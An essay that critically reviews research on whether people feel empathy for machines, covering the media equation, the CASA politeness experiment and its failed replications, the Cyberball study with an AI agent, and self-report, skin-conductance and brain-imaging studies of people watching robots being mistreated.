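# Do people feel empathy for machines as they do for people? The media equation and its limits

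## The media equation and what would count as a test of it

The media equation is the claim that people respond to computers, television and other media as they do to real people and places. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, professors of communication at Stanford University, based it on thirty-five studies in *The Media Equation* (1996). In these studies, a machine or a picture took the place of a person or a physical scene. The research programme behind the book is called CASA, short for "computers are social actors". Its best-known experiments test whether people are polite to a computer, enjoy its flattery or cooperate with it as a teammate.

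In the part on emotion, Reeves and Nass's table of contents lists chapters on good versus bad, negativity and arousal, but none on empathy. Researchers who ask whether people feel for a suffering robot as they would for a suffering person are extending the media equation to a case that Reeves and Nass did not single out.

Reeves and Nass write that people's interactions with media are "fundamentally social and natural, just like interactions in real life". "Social" covers rules such as politeness, and "natural" covers responses to the physical world, such as paying attention to anything that moves toward you. They hold that the equation applies to everyone they tested, from children to technology experts, that plain text on an ordinary screen is enough to trigger these responses, and that thinking does not make them go away. They allow that people can treat a computer as a mere tool, but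 say that doing so takes effort, tends to fail when people are tired or distracted, and is hard to keep up.

That allowance makes the claim harder to refute. If a study finds no social response, a defender can reply that the participants were thinking hard, unless the researchers controlled how much attention participants could spare. It is also unclear how literally to take "equation". Reeves and Nass call "fundamentally" the key word in their sentence, which suggests a likeness in kind. The book's publisher, CSLI Publications, advertises the stronger claim that interactions with media are "identical to real social relationships".

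### Old brains and mindless responses

Reeves and Nass explain the media equation by evolution. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, and anything that seemed to come closer was coming closer, so people were right to respond to such cues at once, without checking them. Machines that give the same cues have existed for only a few decades, far too short a time for human brains to adapt. So when a computer uses language, takes turns or gives praise, it triggers the response that evolved for dealing with people. Reeves and Nass think people's default is "When in doubt, treat it as human."

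They illustrate this with a story about a US congressional hearing on television violence. The entertainer Shari Lewis brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, and had it make a statement. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop. None of the senators laughed right away, though presumably none of them believed the puppet held opinions.

As Heyselaar (2023) points out in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, the argument implies that if the mechanism took thousands of years to form, thirty years of living with computers should not weaken it. But when Heyselaar repeated the best-known CASA experiment, on politeness to a computer, the results went against this prediction. Researchers still apply the idea to newer machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that it will hold for chatbots built on large language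 models, on the grounds that these are still an emerging technology.

Reeves and Nass call the responses automatic and "mindless". Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had used that word for behaviour that looks thoughtful but follows an old script, without processing relevant new information. In the CASA experiments, the neglected information is that the other party is a machine. Participants know this and would say so if asked, but they do not act on it.

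Reeves and Nass distinguish the media equation from anthropomorphism, which they define as a mistaken belief that inanimate objects are human. They think such beliefs are rare and cannot explain responses that nearly everyone shows. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the 1992 talk that introduced the programme, Nass still described the results as showing that computer-sophisticated people "exhibit anthropomorphism". By 2000, Nass and Youngme Moon listed anthropomorphism among the explanations that could not account for the results. The distinction has also proved hard to maintain. *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012) describes an experiment that varied whether a health website showed a human-like character and how interactive the site was. It reports evidence for what it calls mindless anthropomorphism, in which people judged the site in human terms without consciously thinking of it as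 human. If anthropomorphism can be mindless, then showing that people don't explicitly believe a machine is human does not rule out anthropomorphism.

Heyselaar quotes the book's passage about responses that "require a lot of effort" but inserts the word "anthropomorphic" in brackets, which reverses the passage's meaning. In the book, the effortful responses are those in which people manage to treat media as tools or as mere images.

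### The CASA recipe

Reeves and Nass set out a simple method as a list of steps. The researcher starts with a social science finding about how people respond to each other, for example that people like those who flatter them, and replaces one of the people with a computer. This gives the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. The researcher then repeats the experiment behind the original finding with the same substitution, such as a computer tutor for a human tutor. The experiment succeeds if its results match those of the original study.

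*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) tested whether findings about human teams also hold when the teammate is a computer. Earlier research had shown that people who see themselves as part of a team feel more similar to their teammates, cooperate more and conform more, and that a shared label and a shared fate create a team. In the study, fifty-six students ranked twelve items, such as a flashlight and a pistol, by their value for survival in the desert. Each student then exchanged views on the items with a computer and ranked them again. The experimenters told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer"; the rest each worked as a "blue individual" with a "green computer". Within each group, half were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and half that they would be judged on their own work alone.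 The computer gave everyone identical information, and its rankings always differed from the student's by the same rule.

Shared fate had a clear effect. Students who expected the same evaluation as the computer felt more like a team with it, saw themselves as more similar to it and more cooperative, rated its information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its own. The label had no effect on any measure.

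The abstract concludes that the effects of being in a team with a computer "are the same as" those of being in a team with a human. But no student in the experiment worked with a human. The experiment compared one group of computer users with another, and the claim about human teams rests on earlier studies with other participants and other tasks. In some of the studies that Nass and colleagues cite, labels create team feeling among people. The label did not do so here, so the computer apparently failed to match a human teammate. They suggest that a label might also fail between two humans who do not share a fate. The experiment could have settled this by including a group of students paired with a human teammate.

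Paul Dourish, then at Apple Research Laboratories, raised a different objection in a review of *The Media Equation*. He accepted the results but doubted that they supported the conclusion. Someone who reads an annoying article, scrunches up the newspaper and throws it away is not treating the newspaper as a social actor. The story has social significance, and Dourish thinks Reeves and Nass confuse the medium with its content. The objection also applies to empathy, because a viewer who is upset to see a man beat a robot may feel for the robot or may be upset about the man.

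### What empathy consists of

Psychologists don't agree on a definition of empathy, but most divide it into a cognitive and an affective part. Suppose someone slicing bread cuts deep into her hand while a colleague watches.

The colleague understands that the cut hurts and that she is afraid of needing stitches. This is *cognitive empathy*, understanding or imagining another's state. He also winces and feels some of her alarm, which is *affective empathy*, feeling something in response to another's emotional state. (Some researchers reserve the term for a feeling that resembles the other person's.) If he is sorry for her and wants her to be all right, he feels *empathic concern*, also known as sympathy. If the sight of the blood makes him queasy and he wants to get out of the kitchen, he feels *personal distress*, which is focused on himself. The two can occur together. Leaving the room would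 be enough to end his distress, but he would have to help her to relieve his concern.

Fabi, Weber and Leuthold (2019), in *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, showed 58 students pictures of people in physical pain, in grief or in no pain. Grief produced more empathic concern, and physical pain produced more personal distress. This is a reason for caution in reading the research on robots, where the typical victim suffers something that looks like physical harm. It seems possible to feel personal distress without believing that the victim has feelings, since a crunching noise or a twisted limb may be unpleasant in itself. Empathic concern is harder to explain without that belief.

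A definition of empathy can also settle the question before it is tested. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* (Chin, Haring and Kim, 2023) defines empathy toward robots as a capacity to perceive them as if they had human-like mental and emotional states. Under this definition, a response triggered by cues alone, without that perception, would not count as empathy, even though it is the response Reeves and Nass would predict.

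### How researchers measure it, and what each measure can miss

Most measures of empathy are questionnaires. In *Measures of empathy and compassion*, Vieten, Rubanovich and colleagues (2024) found 503 measures in the literature, of which 412 rely on self-report. In a standard one, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), people rate how well 28 statements fit them, seven each for perspective taking, fantasy (imagining oneself into the feelings of others), empathic concern and personal distress (*Empathy and Its Relationship With Social Functioning*). The first two count as cognitive empathy and the last two as affective empathy. Researchers who study machines often reword the items to ask about a robot.

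In its original form, the IRI measures a general tendency, which is a rather poor predictor of what people feel on a given occasion. Fabi and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.24 to 0.35 from earlier work, and in their own experiment the tendency had no significant influence. To measure what people feel in the moment, researchers ask them how well certain adjectives describe their feelings. "Compassionate", "tender" and "moved" are used for empathic concern, and "alarmed", "upset" and "disturbed" for personal distress.

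Self-reports have well-known weaknesses. Vieten and colleagues point out that people can tell what the questions measure, so they can give the answer that flatters them or pleases the experimenter. People might also underreport empathy for a machine, since pity for a toy robot is a little embarrassing to admit. They may not know how empathic they are, either. Vieten and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 studies with 14,327 participants, in which self-reported cognitive empathy accounted for about 1% of the variation in performance on tasks that measure it. Self-reports of affective empathy may be more accurate. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.31 between questionnaire and task for affective empathy, and essentially none for cognitive empathy.

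Questionnaires are a problem for testing the media equation. Reeves and Nass argue that people are unaware of their social responses to media, so asking about them is of little use. But someone who tells an experimenter "I felt sorry for the robot" is aware of the response. Either empathy for machines is not mindless in Reeves and Nass's sense, or it begins mindlessly and people notice it afterwards. A rating scale cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

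Skin conductance can be measured without asking people what they feel. It tracks sweat gland activity, which rises with arousal, but it does not show what the arousal is about. *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity* lists attention, habituation and mental effort as influences alongside emotion. In *Facial thermal variations*, responses were larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones but did not differ between pleasant and unpleasant pictures. A jump in skin conductance while someone smashes a robot could therefore reflect pity, surprise or glee. *Empathy development from adolescence to adulthood and its consistency across targets* interprets skin conductance together with people's own ratings for this reason.

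The two main forms of brain recording are functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows roughly where activity changes, and electroencephalography (EEG), which shows when. Chin and colleagues describe a study in which the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex responded similarly when participants received a shock and when their romantic partner did. Activity in these regions could also accompany an emotion other than empathy, because Chin and colleagues list both among the regions that process emotional information in general. They add that the field has no established method and that robots differ greatly from study to study, which makes it risky to compare results directly.

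Behaviour is useful evidence because it requires something of the participant, who may hesitate to strike a robot, help it, or give up money for it. But behaviour doesn't establish the motive. Someone may hesitate because of pity or because the robot looks expensive. Even help for a human victim is ambiguous. *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern* notes that personal distress can also lead people to help, in order to end their own discomfort. Participants in a laboratory are also dealing with an experimenter, and Dourish thinks that this relationship tends to outweigh whatever is social in the task itself.

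### Three claims and the comparisons they need

"People feel empathy for machines" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest often passes for evidence for the strongest.

- **Sensitivity to mistreatment:** people respond more to a mistreated machine than to a well-treated one.
- **Same pattern:** people respond to the machine in the same way as to a person. The same treatment raises or lowers the same components of empathy.
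- **Equal strength:** people respond to the machine as strongly as to a person.

Let *M* be the rise in some response, such as rated pity, when the treatment of a machine changes from kind to cruel, and let *H* be the corresponding rise when the victim is a person. Sensitivity to mistreatment requires only that *M* is greater than zero. A matching pattern requires *M* and *H* to have the same sign across the components of empathy and whatever else the researchers vary. Equal strength requires *M* and *H* to be the same size, or to differ by less than a margin the researchers fix in advance.

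Suppose mistreatment raises pity on a ten-point scale from 2 to 5 for a robot and from 2 to 9 for a person. Then *M* is 3 and *H* is 7. People are sensitive to the robot's mistreatment, and on this measure the pattern is the same for both, but the response to the person is more than twice as strong. A study with only the robot would have found the rise from 2 to 5 but could not have shown how it compares with the response to a person.

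A test of sensitivity to mistreatment needs two groups, or two films, that differ in how someone treats the same machine. It helps to add an ordinary object that is damaged in the same way, because people may dislike watching anything break. The other two claims compare machines with people, so testing them requires a condition in the same study in which a person takes the machine's place. Studies that follow the CASA recipe usually take their human results from an older publication instead. This can show that two effects point in the same direction, which is some evidence for a shared pattern, but the older participants faced a different situation and often answered on a different scale. If the results differ, nobody can tell whether the machine or the change of setting is responsible, and if they agree, the agreement may be a coincidence of design. The sizes of the effects are even harder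 to compare, because 5 out of 10 on one questionnaire has no fixed relation to 5 out of 10 on another.

A comparison with a human can still mislead. If a study finds no significant difference between responses to a robot and to a person, that doesn't show the responses are equal, because the study may have had too few participants to detect a difference. Heyselaar calculated that 128 people, split between two groups, are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference of half a standard deviation. The human condition must also be believable. Researchers aren't allowed to hurt anyone, so they use actors or staged films, and participants who see through the staging will feel less for the person. That lowers *H* and makes responses to the robot look closer to responses to a human than they are.

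## Politeness to a computer tutor, and the replication that failed

Researchers usually trace CASA to one experiment on whether people are polite to a computer. Nass, Steuer and Tauber published it in 1994. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reported it again, along with a second study in which the computers had voices. The original experiment was about politeness, not pity, but people have cited it for thirty years as proof that we treat machines as we treat each other.

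People give kinder and more uniform answers to someone who asks about themselves than to a third party who asks the same question. Reeves and Nass illustrate this with Ed Koch, a former mayor of New York who liked to ask people "How am I doing?" Few would tell him to his face that he was doing badly, though they might tell a pollster. Following the CASA method, the researchers replaced the person asking with a computer.

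### A tutor that praises itself

Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part, ten in each of three conditions. Each sat at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked after each one how much the student already knew. The students believed that their answers determined which facts they would see next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.

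The computer then gave them a 12-item multiple-choice test. Not all the questions had an objectively correct answer, but the computer told every student that they had got the same eight right. As it went through the questions, it also displayed praise for its own tutoring, to make clear what a polite evaluation would be. The researchers avoided other human touches by having the computer call itself "this computer", never "I", and use no language that suggested emotions.

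Finally, the students rated the tutoring and the scoring on 21 items, with adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". One group typed their ratings on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and the third filled in a paper questionnaire.

Students who evaluated the tutor on the same computer gave it an average index score of 5.6 out of 10, and those who used another computer gave it 4.5. The test statistic that Heyselaar quotes from the original report (*t* = 3.5) implies a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. The answers also varied less on the same computer, with an average standard deviation per item of 2.0 against 2.5. This second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers treated the 21 items as separate pieces of evidence, although the same few students answered all of them. One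 student who disliked everything would have widened the spread on most of the items at once.

### Why the researchers called it politeness

All the students had the same lesson, test and praise. The groups differed only in where they gave their ratings, so the gap between them had to come from that or from chance. Reeves and Nass ruled out several explanations other than politeness. The position of the second computer could not explain the lower ratings, because students who answered on paper gave lower ratings too. None of the students mentioned politeness when asked, which counted against the idea that they had guessed the purpose of the experiment and were trying to help. The effect was also the same with speech as with plain text.

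Reeves and Nass also considered the objection that people are polite to the programmer rather than to the computer. They replied that no participant reported thinking about the programmer, and that the people who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. If they had been sparing that person's feelings, they should have been just as kind on the second machine.

The second reply is good, but the first fits poorly with the rest of the argument. When Reeves and Nass told the participants about the prediction, all of them said that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer and never would. Reeves and Nass took this denial as evidence that the politeness was unconscious. But if people cannot report that they were being polite, it is hard to see why we should trust their reports that they weren't thinking about the programmer.

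Another possible explanation is that the students were being polite to the experimenters, who would read their answers on the computer, rather than to the computer itself. Students who moved to another machine or to a sheet of paper may have felt that their ratings were separate from the record of the session, and so felt freer to be frank.

The experiment also didn't ask anyone to evaluate a human tutor, so it could not show that people are as polite to computers as they are to other people. In a study of interviews by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants made more effort to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that the computer "did not merit equivalent social status".

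### The replication

Heyselaar was the first to repeat the original experiment step by step, nearly thirty years later, in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She used the scripts and materials from the appendices of the original reports but left out the paper questionnaire, because people might answer differently on paper than on screen for reasons unrelated to politeness. Of her 132 participants, 74 rated the computer that had taught them on that same computer, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room.

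Both groups gave the tutor an average rating of 5.7. The difference in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) was −0.03, so ratings given on the same computer were very slightly less positive. The spread of the answers was also similar (2.2 on the same computer, 2.1 on the other).

How much this rules out depends on the precision of the estimate. With groups of 74 and 58, the standard error of *d* is approximately

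√(1/74 + 1/58 + *d*²/(2 × 132)) ≈ 0.175,

and the 95% confidence interval is −0.03 ± 1.96 × 0.175, or about −0.37 to 0.31. The same calculation for the original experiment, with ten people per group and a *d* of about 1.6, gives an interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.6. The two intervals do not overlap. Heyselaar's data are incompatible with an effect anywhere near as large as the one Nass and his co-authors reported, at least for Dutch students in 2022. They are compatible with a small effect, of 0.2 or 0.3, in the direction that CASA predicts.

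The effect may have been small from the start. With ten people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.3, an experiment of that size would have detected it about one time in ten, and the measured effect would then have been at least three times the real one. Because journal editors prefer significant results, people would have read about that experiment rather than the ones that found nothing. Nobody can show that this happened in 1994, but this explanation doesn't require any change in how people respond to computers.

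Heyselaar mentions two limits of her study. She used a modern Dell because she could not obtain the original model of computer, a black NeXT machine with a monochrome screen. Also, people now tend to assume that computers share data, so participants using the second machine may have thought the first would receive their answers, and been polite on both.

The averages fit this second possibility rather well. Both of Heyselaar's groups averaged 5.7, close to the 5.6 of the supposedly polite Stanford students and well above the 4.5 of the frank ones. But the comparison spans three decades and two countries, and Dutch students may simply have liked the tutor more. A paper questionnaire handed to a person outside the laboratory would have helped, since participants would not expect their answers to be uploaded automatically.

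### Trying it with a robot

FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1999 work and records it as failed. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) made that attempt with a humanoid robot. If the effect had disappeared because a desktop computer that avoids the word "I" gives people very little to respond to, it should come back with a machine that talks and gestures.

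In their experiment, 107 students at a military university in Munich each chatted for about 90 seconds with Pepper, a child-sized robot with a face and moving arms. An operator in another room secretly controlled it. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours, and said that the bare laboratory walls made it so uncomfortable that it planned to paint them glitter-pink. The students then rated Pepper aloud, answering questions from Pepper itself, a smaller robot or a tablet.

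On a five-point likability scale, Pepper scored 3.05 when it asked the questions itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked, and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Neither of the last two scores differed significantly from the first. Ratings of the conversation also showed no sign of politeness, and were highest when the tablet asked.

This is weaker evidence against politeness than the word "failed" suggests. The gap between the two robots was in the predicted direction (*d* = 0.41), and its confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.88, so a fairly large effect remains possible. The tablet result is harder to reconcile with CASA, under which people should have been most honest when answering on the tablet. Leichtmann and Nitsch also point out that the chat was short and harmless. Participants may therefore have had no criticism of the robot to hold back out of politeness.

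### Has the novelty worn off?

Heyselaar thinks the original effect was real and has since faded. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers every day used them mostly for word processing and e-mail. A computer that taught them, tested them and praised its own performance was new, and people tend to rate new technology highly until they get used to it. She cites experiments in which children learned more from a robot tutor at first but lost the advantage within three weeks, and a study in which people chatted with the same bot for three weeks and found it less likable and less intimate each time. On this view, CASA applies to emerging technologies and stops applying as each becomes ordinary, which contradicts Reeves and Nass's evolutionary argument.

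To support the idea, Heyselaar sorts earlier experiments by how novel the machine was. A talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot asking for help in 2016 and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa all produced social responses, while a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 did not. The pattern fits the idea, but she classified the machines after the results were known. It is unclear why robots would have been novel in 2016 but no longer novel five years later. The 2003 "chatbot" was a set of web and telephone surveys to which the researchers had added humanlike features, and such surveys were hardly an old technology at the time.

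Some of the reported replications are doubtful too. Heyselaar lists Carolus and colleagues (2018) among those who replicated the CASA effect. They repeated the politeness experiment with smartphones and 108 participants. Those who rated a phone on the phone itself were no kinder to it than those who rated it on another unfamiliar phone. Only those who answered on their own phone were more critical.

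The robot experiment also counts against her explanation. If novelty makes people polite to machines, the 107 students in Munich should have been polite, since only five of them had taken part in a robot experiment before and few people have a Pepper robot at home.

A better test would use the newer agents that Heyselaar expects still to trigger social responses. Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024) came close in *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*. Their 244 participants played Cyberball, an on-screen ball-tossing game that psychologists use to study exclusion. Each played online with a human and an AI agent, and knew which was which. In some games the human threw the ball to the agent a fair number of times. In others the human threw only to the participant. When people watch one human exclude another in this game, they tend to compensate by throwing the excluded player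 more balls. Zhou and colleagues found that participants did the same for the AI.

So at least one kind of social response to a machine survived into the 2020s, among people who knew that the player was artificial. Younger participants were less likely to show it, as one would expect if familiarity weakens the response. But age is a crude measure of familiarity, because the participants ranged from 18 to 62, and people that far apart in age differ in much besides their experience with AI. Younger people may have seen the whole thing as a game and the computer-controlled player as just part of it. Brogan reports in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, an article from the researchers' own university, that older participants were also more likely to perceive the treatment of the agent as unfair. Younger participants may have cared just as much about fairness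 but noticed less unfairness.

According to Brogan, the researchers suggest that as people work with AI agents more often, they will respond to them more automatically and include them as team members without thinking. Heyselaar's view implies the opposite, that the same experience would make people less inclined to include them. An experiment that followed the same people over months of use could show which prediction is right, unlike a comparison of age groups on a single occasion.

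In 2019, *Menselijke chatbots* ("Humanlike chatbots"), a Dutch experiment by Liebrecht and Van der Weegen, had 125 participants converse with customer-service chatbots. Some of the bots wrote in a "conversational human voice", a personal style that companies use to sound less corporate. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) describes a near-replication that tested whether the findings still hold now that chatbots have changed so much. The human voice again gave people a stronger sense that someone was there, which in turn improved their opinion of the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

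The novelty explanation predicts shrinking effects, but effects also usually shrink when anyone repeats a published experiment, because first estimates tend to be too high. The technology had also changed. People who now talk to far more fluent systems may find a customer-service bot with a chatty script less impressive than it was in 2019, even if they respond to the better systems as socially as ever. People could also have learned separate habits for dealing with machines without losing interest in them.

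Novelty may still matter, but the simpler explanation for the politeness experiment is that the original effect was small or absent and a very small study exaggerated it. This explains Heyselaar's result, the mixed results with smartphones and the robot result without having to decide which machines were novel in which year. It doesn't explain Cyberball, where people responded to unfair treatment and didn't have to spare the machine's feelings. Some of CASA's other claims may therefore be true even if its founding experiment is unreliable.

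### What politeness has to do with empathy

Researchers still build on the politeness result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, calls CASA "a useful theoretical anchor" for thinking about etiquette between people and machines. But we would learn little about empathy from the original finding even if it were secure.

A guest might praise a dull soup in the same words for different reasons. She may feel empathic concern, being sorry for the cook, who spent all afternoon on it, and wanting to spare him disappointment. She may only want to avoid an awkward silence. Or she may say "delicious" because it is customary, without thinking of the cook at all.

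Reeves and Nass write that people in their laboratory "have taken great care not to make a computer feel bad", which sounds like the first of these, but their theory fits the last one much better. If politeness is an automatic rule that people follow without noticing, they can be polite to a computer without feeling anything for it, and nobody in the experiment reported any such feeling. Participants rated a tutoring session, but the researchers didn't ask them about sympathy or unease, or take physiological measurements that might have detected an emotion.

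Politeness is even harder to interpret with today's chatbots, because users may believe that a courteous request gets a better answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that exaggerated politeness brings no reliable benefit, and that the relation between tone and quality is not stable from one generation of models to the next. But a user who believes that politeness works may still type "please" for that reason.

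The failed replications are equally weak evidence against empathy for machines, because people could stop being polite to machines and still pity them. The computer tutor doesn't appear to suffer, and a poor rating has no visible consequences for it. The students at Radboud who rated it frankly might still have winced if the experimenter had hit a robot with a hammer.

The Cyberball experiment comes closer to testing empathy because it has a victim. Zhou and colleagues found that participants felt more sympathy for the agent when the human player excluded it than when that player treated it fairly. This is evidence that people are sensitive to the mistreatment of a machine. Participants' throws to the agent would have been weaker evidence on their own, since a player can throw to a neglected party to keep the game going or to follow a rule about taking turns.

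But although participants sympathized with the agent, they did not think any worse of the human who excluded it. In games where all the players are human, observers tend to dislike the person who excludes another, as well as sympathizing with the one left out. Zhou and colleagues take the lack of blame to mean that, on reflection, people did not regard the agent as comparable to a human. It also counts against the claim that people respond to machines as they do to people, although the human results come from earlier studies and a different setting might explain some of the difference. Being left out of a ball game is also a mild injury, and people might blame someone more readily for beating a robot than for not throwing it a ball.

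## Watching a robot being hurt: self-report, skin conductance and brain recordings

The agent in the Cyberball experiment was only denied a few throws of an imaginary ball. Other researchers have shown people much harsher treatment, in which someone chokes, beats, cuts or shocks a robot. The participants did not cause the harm and cannot stop it. As they watch, the researchers record what they say they feel, how much they sweat or their brain activity.

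Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany ran the most widely reported experiments of this kind. The robot they showed being hurt was Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur about the size of a small dog.

### Strangling a toy dinosaur

In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) showed 40 people two videos of the robot Pleo, both described in The Verge's *The robots are coming, but will we love them?* In the friendly video, a hand strokes Pleo's neck and body while it purrs and wags its tail. In the other, the same hand wraps Pleo's head in plastic, hits it repeatedly and strangles it with a makeshift noose, while Pleo roars and flails its legs for about a minute.

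Participants showed more physiological arousal, measured by skin conductance, during the torture video than during the friendly one. After the torture video, they also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings and expressed empathic concern for the robot.

So people are sensitive to the mistreatment of a robot. The self-reports also show that the feelings were unpleasant and that some of them concerned Pleo, which skin conductance cannot show. But the self-reports may be biased because every participant watched both videos, and someone who has just seen a hand pet a robot dinosaur and then strangle it can guess which answer the experimenters expect.

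The paper cites the media equation, but its videos didn't show anyone hurting a human or damaging an ordinary object, so the experiment could not compare reactions to robots with reactions to people or objects.

### A woman, a robot and a green box

The follow-up experiment added both comparisons. Fourteen new participants watched videos in an fMRI scanner of someone treating a woman, Pleo or a box either affectionately or violently. The woman got the same treatment as the robot, including the plastic bag and the noose. Bushwick reports in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, a *Scientific American* podcast, that the woman's clothes, the robot and the box were all green.

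The researchers reported that the woman and the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, regions deep in the brain that neuroscientists have long associated with emotion. But their summaries differ on when this happened. *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, 2013), the first conference report, attributes the similar activity to watching violence, while the press release of April 2013, *Humans feel empathy for robots*, attributes it to watching affection. Both report that participants showed more concern for the woman when they watched the abuse. The full journal article followed in 2014, and later researchers cite it for the finding that the right putamen, a structure near the centre of the brain, was more active when the victim of the violence was the woman than when it was the robot.

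Most of the press coverage left out this second half of the result. The press release was titled "similar brain function when robots are treated the same as humans". The subheading of Bushwick's piece said that people watching a beaten robot felt similar emotions as for a human, though the text below it correctly reported that abuse of the human caused more concern. Mental Floss wrote that when people watched robots and humans being abused "the brain acted the same". Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* also reported "the same neural patterns", though it mentioned that the sample was small.

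Scientists have made the same mistake. *Can You Activate Me?* (Manzi, Di Dio and colleagues, 2021), a short review of brain research on robots, cites the 2014 article as finding no differences in regions of "emotional resonance" between violence against a human and violence against a robot.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten encouraged this reading to some extent. In a comment that Mental Floss quotes, she wrote that the team "did not find large differences" and had expected the emotional processing of the robot videos to be "considerably weaker". But an experiment with only 14 people can easily miss differences. If everyone sees both conditions, the difference between them must be about 0.8 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the corrections that fMRI researchers must make for testing many places in the brain raise that threshold. The difference that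 did appear between the woman and the robot is therefore more informative than the failure to find others.

A more serious problem is that, as The Verge reports, the scans showed no significant difference between the videos of the box and the videos of the woman or the robot. If so, the lack of a difference between the robot and the woman is weak evidence that people feel the same for both, since nobody would draw that conclusion about the box and the woman. Rosenthal-von der Pütten suspected a flaw in the videos, because one participant watching the violent box video had felt sympathy for the person hitting the box, who seemed to hurt her hand. Rosenthal-von der Pütten planned to replace the hand with a hammer in future studies. Her explanation is plausible, but it doesn't make the comparison between the robot and the woman more reliable, since viewers' reactions to the hand could have contributed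 to the brain activity during those videos too.

In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), participants watched either a humanoid robot or a computer being mistreated. They felt sympathy for the robot but not for the computer treated the same way. This makes it less likely that people's sympathy for robots is only a distaste for rough behaviour. It also fits poorly with Reeves and Nass's view that plain text on a screen is enough to make people respond socially.

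### From an active region to an emotion

If the scans had shown identical activity for the woman and the robot, and much less for the box, it would still be unclear what the participants felt. Researchers reason backwards when they see activity in a region and infer the emotion that other studies have linked to it. Even if people who feel empathy show activity in the insula, it doesn't follow that everyone with activity there is feeling empathy, just as not everyone with a fever has flu.

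How far the backward inference can go depends on what else activates the region. Let *E* stand for empathy and *A* for activity in the region. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*E* | *A*) = P(*A* | *E*) P(*E*) / [P(*A* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*A* | not *E*) P(not *E*)].

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher puts the probability that a viewer feels empathy for the robot at 50% before the scan. The region is active on 80% of the occasions when people feel empathy, and on 60% of the occasions when they watch something striking without feeling any. Seeing activity then raises the probability of empathy to only 57%. If the region were active on just 10% of the occasions without empathy, the same observation would raise it to 89%.

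The regions in these studies seem closer to the first case. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which respond to a partner's electric shock as well as to one's own, are part of what many neuroscientists call the "pain matrix". But *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (Cross, Riddoch and colleagues, 2019) points out that these regions also respond to a broad range of conspicuous events unrelated to pain. On a rival account, they detect whatever stands out, such as a noose around a robot dinosaur's neck, and prepare a response to it.

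The same doubt applies to the putamen. Cross and colleagues describe it as a region implicated in emotion, but it is better known for its role in controlling movement. It responded more strongly when the woman was abused, which fits the greater concern for her that participants reported in questionnaires. Without those questionnaires, few people would interpret the putamen's response as pity.

fMRI also has limited resolution. Each point in the image averages over a very large number of nerve cells, so two groups of cells that respond to quite different things can produce the same picture if they lie close together. If people process a robot and a person in the same way, we'd expect similar activity for both, but they could also process them differently in the same part of the brain and show similar activity.

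These limits apply equally to the human and robot conditions. But we have independent reasons to think people feel for a suffering human, and we have none for the robot, which is why researchers ran the scan.

### Cut fingers and pierced faces

Still pictures avoid some of the problems with the videos. They show no torturer for viewers to worry about or despise, researchers can change a single detail between the painful picture and the harmless one, and participants can see enough pictures for the noise in the recordings to average out.

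Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, used this method with 15 students in Japan, 12 of them men. The pictures showed a human or robot hand, as its owner would see it, in everyday accidents such as a knife cutting a finger. In the harmless versions, the knife was a little way from the finger. Each picture appeared for half a second, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the voltage changes that followed. Each student provided more than a hundred usable recordings for each type of picture.

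People usually cite the result for the P3, a positive wave that begins about a third of a second after a picture appears. Suzuki and colleagues divided it into an earlier and a later half. From 350 to 500 milliseconds, responses to painful and harmless pictures differed significantly for human hands (*p* = 0.018) but not for robot hands (*p* = 0.381). From 500 to 650 milliseconds, painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones for both kinds of hand. The researchers concluded that people empathize with robots much as they do with humans, but that the process starts more weakly.

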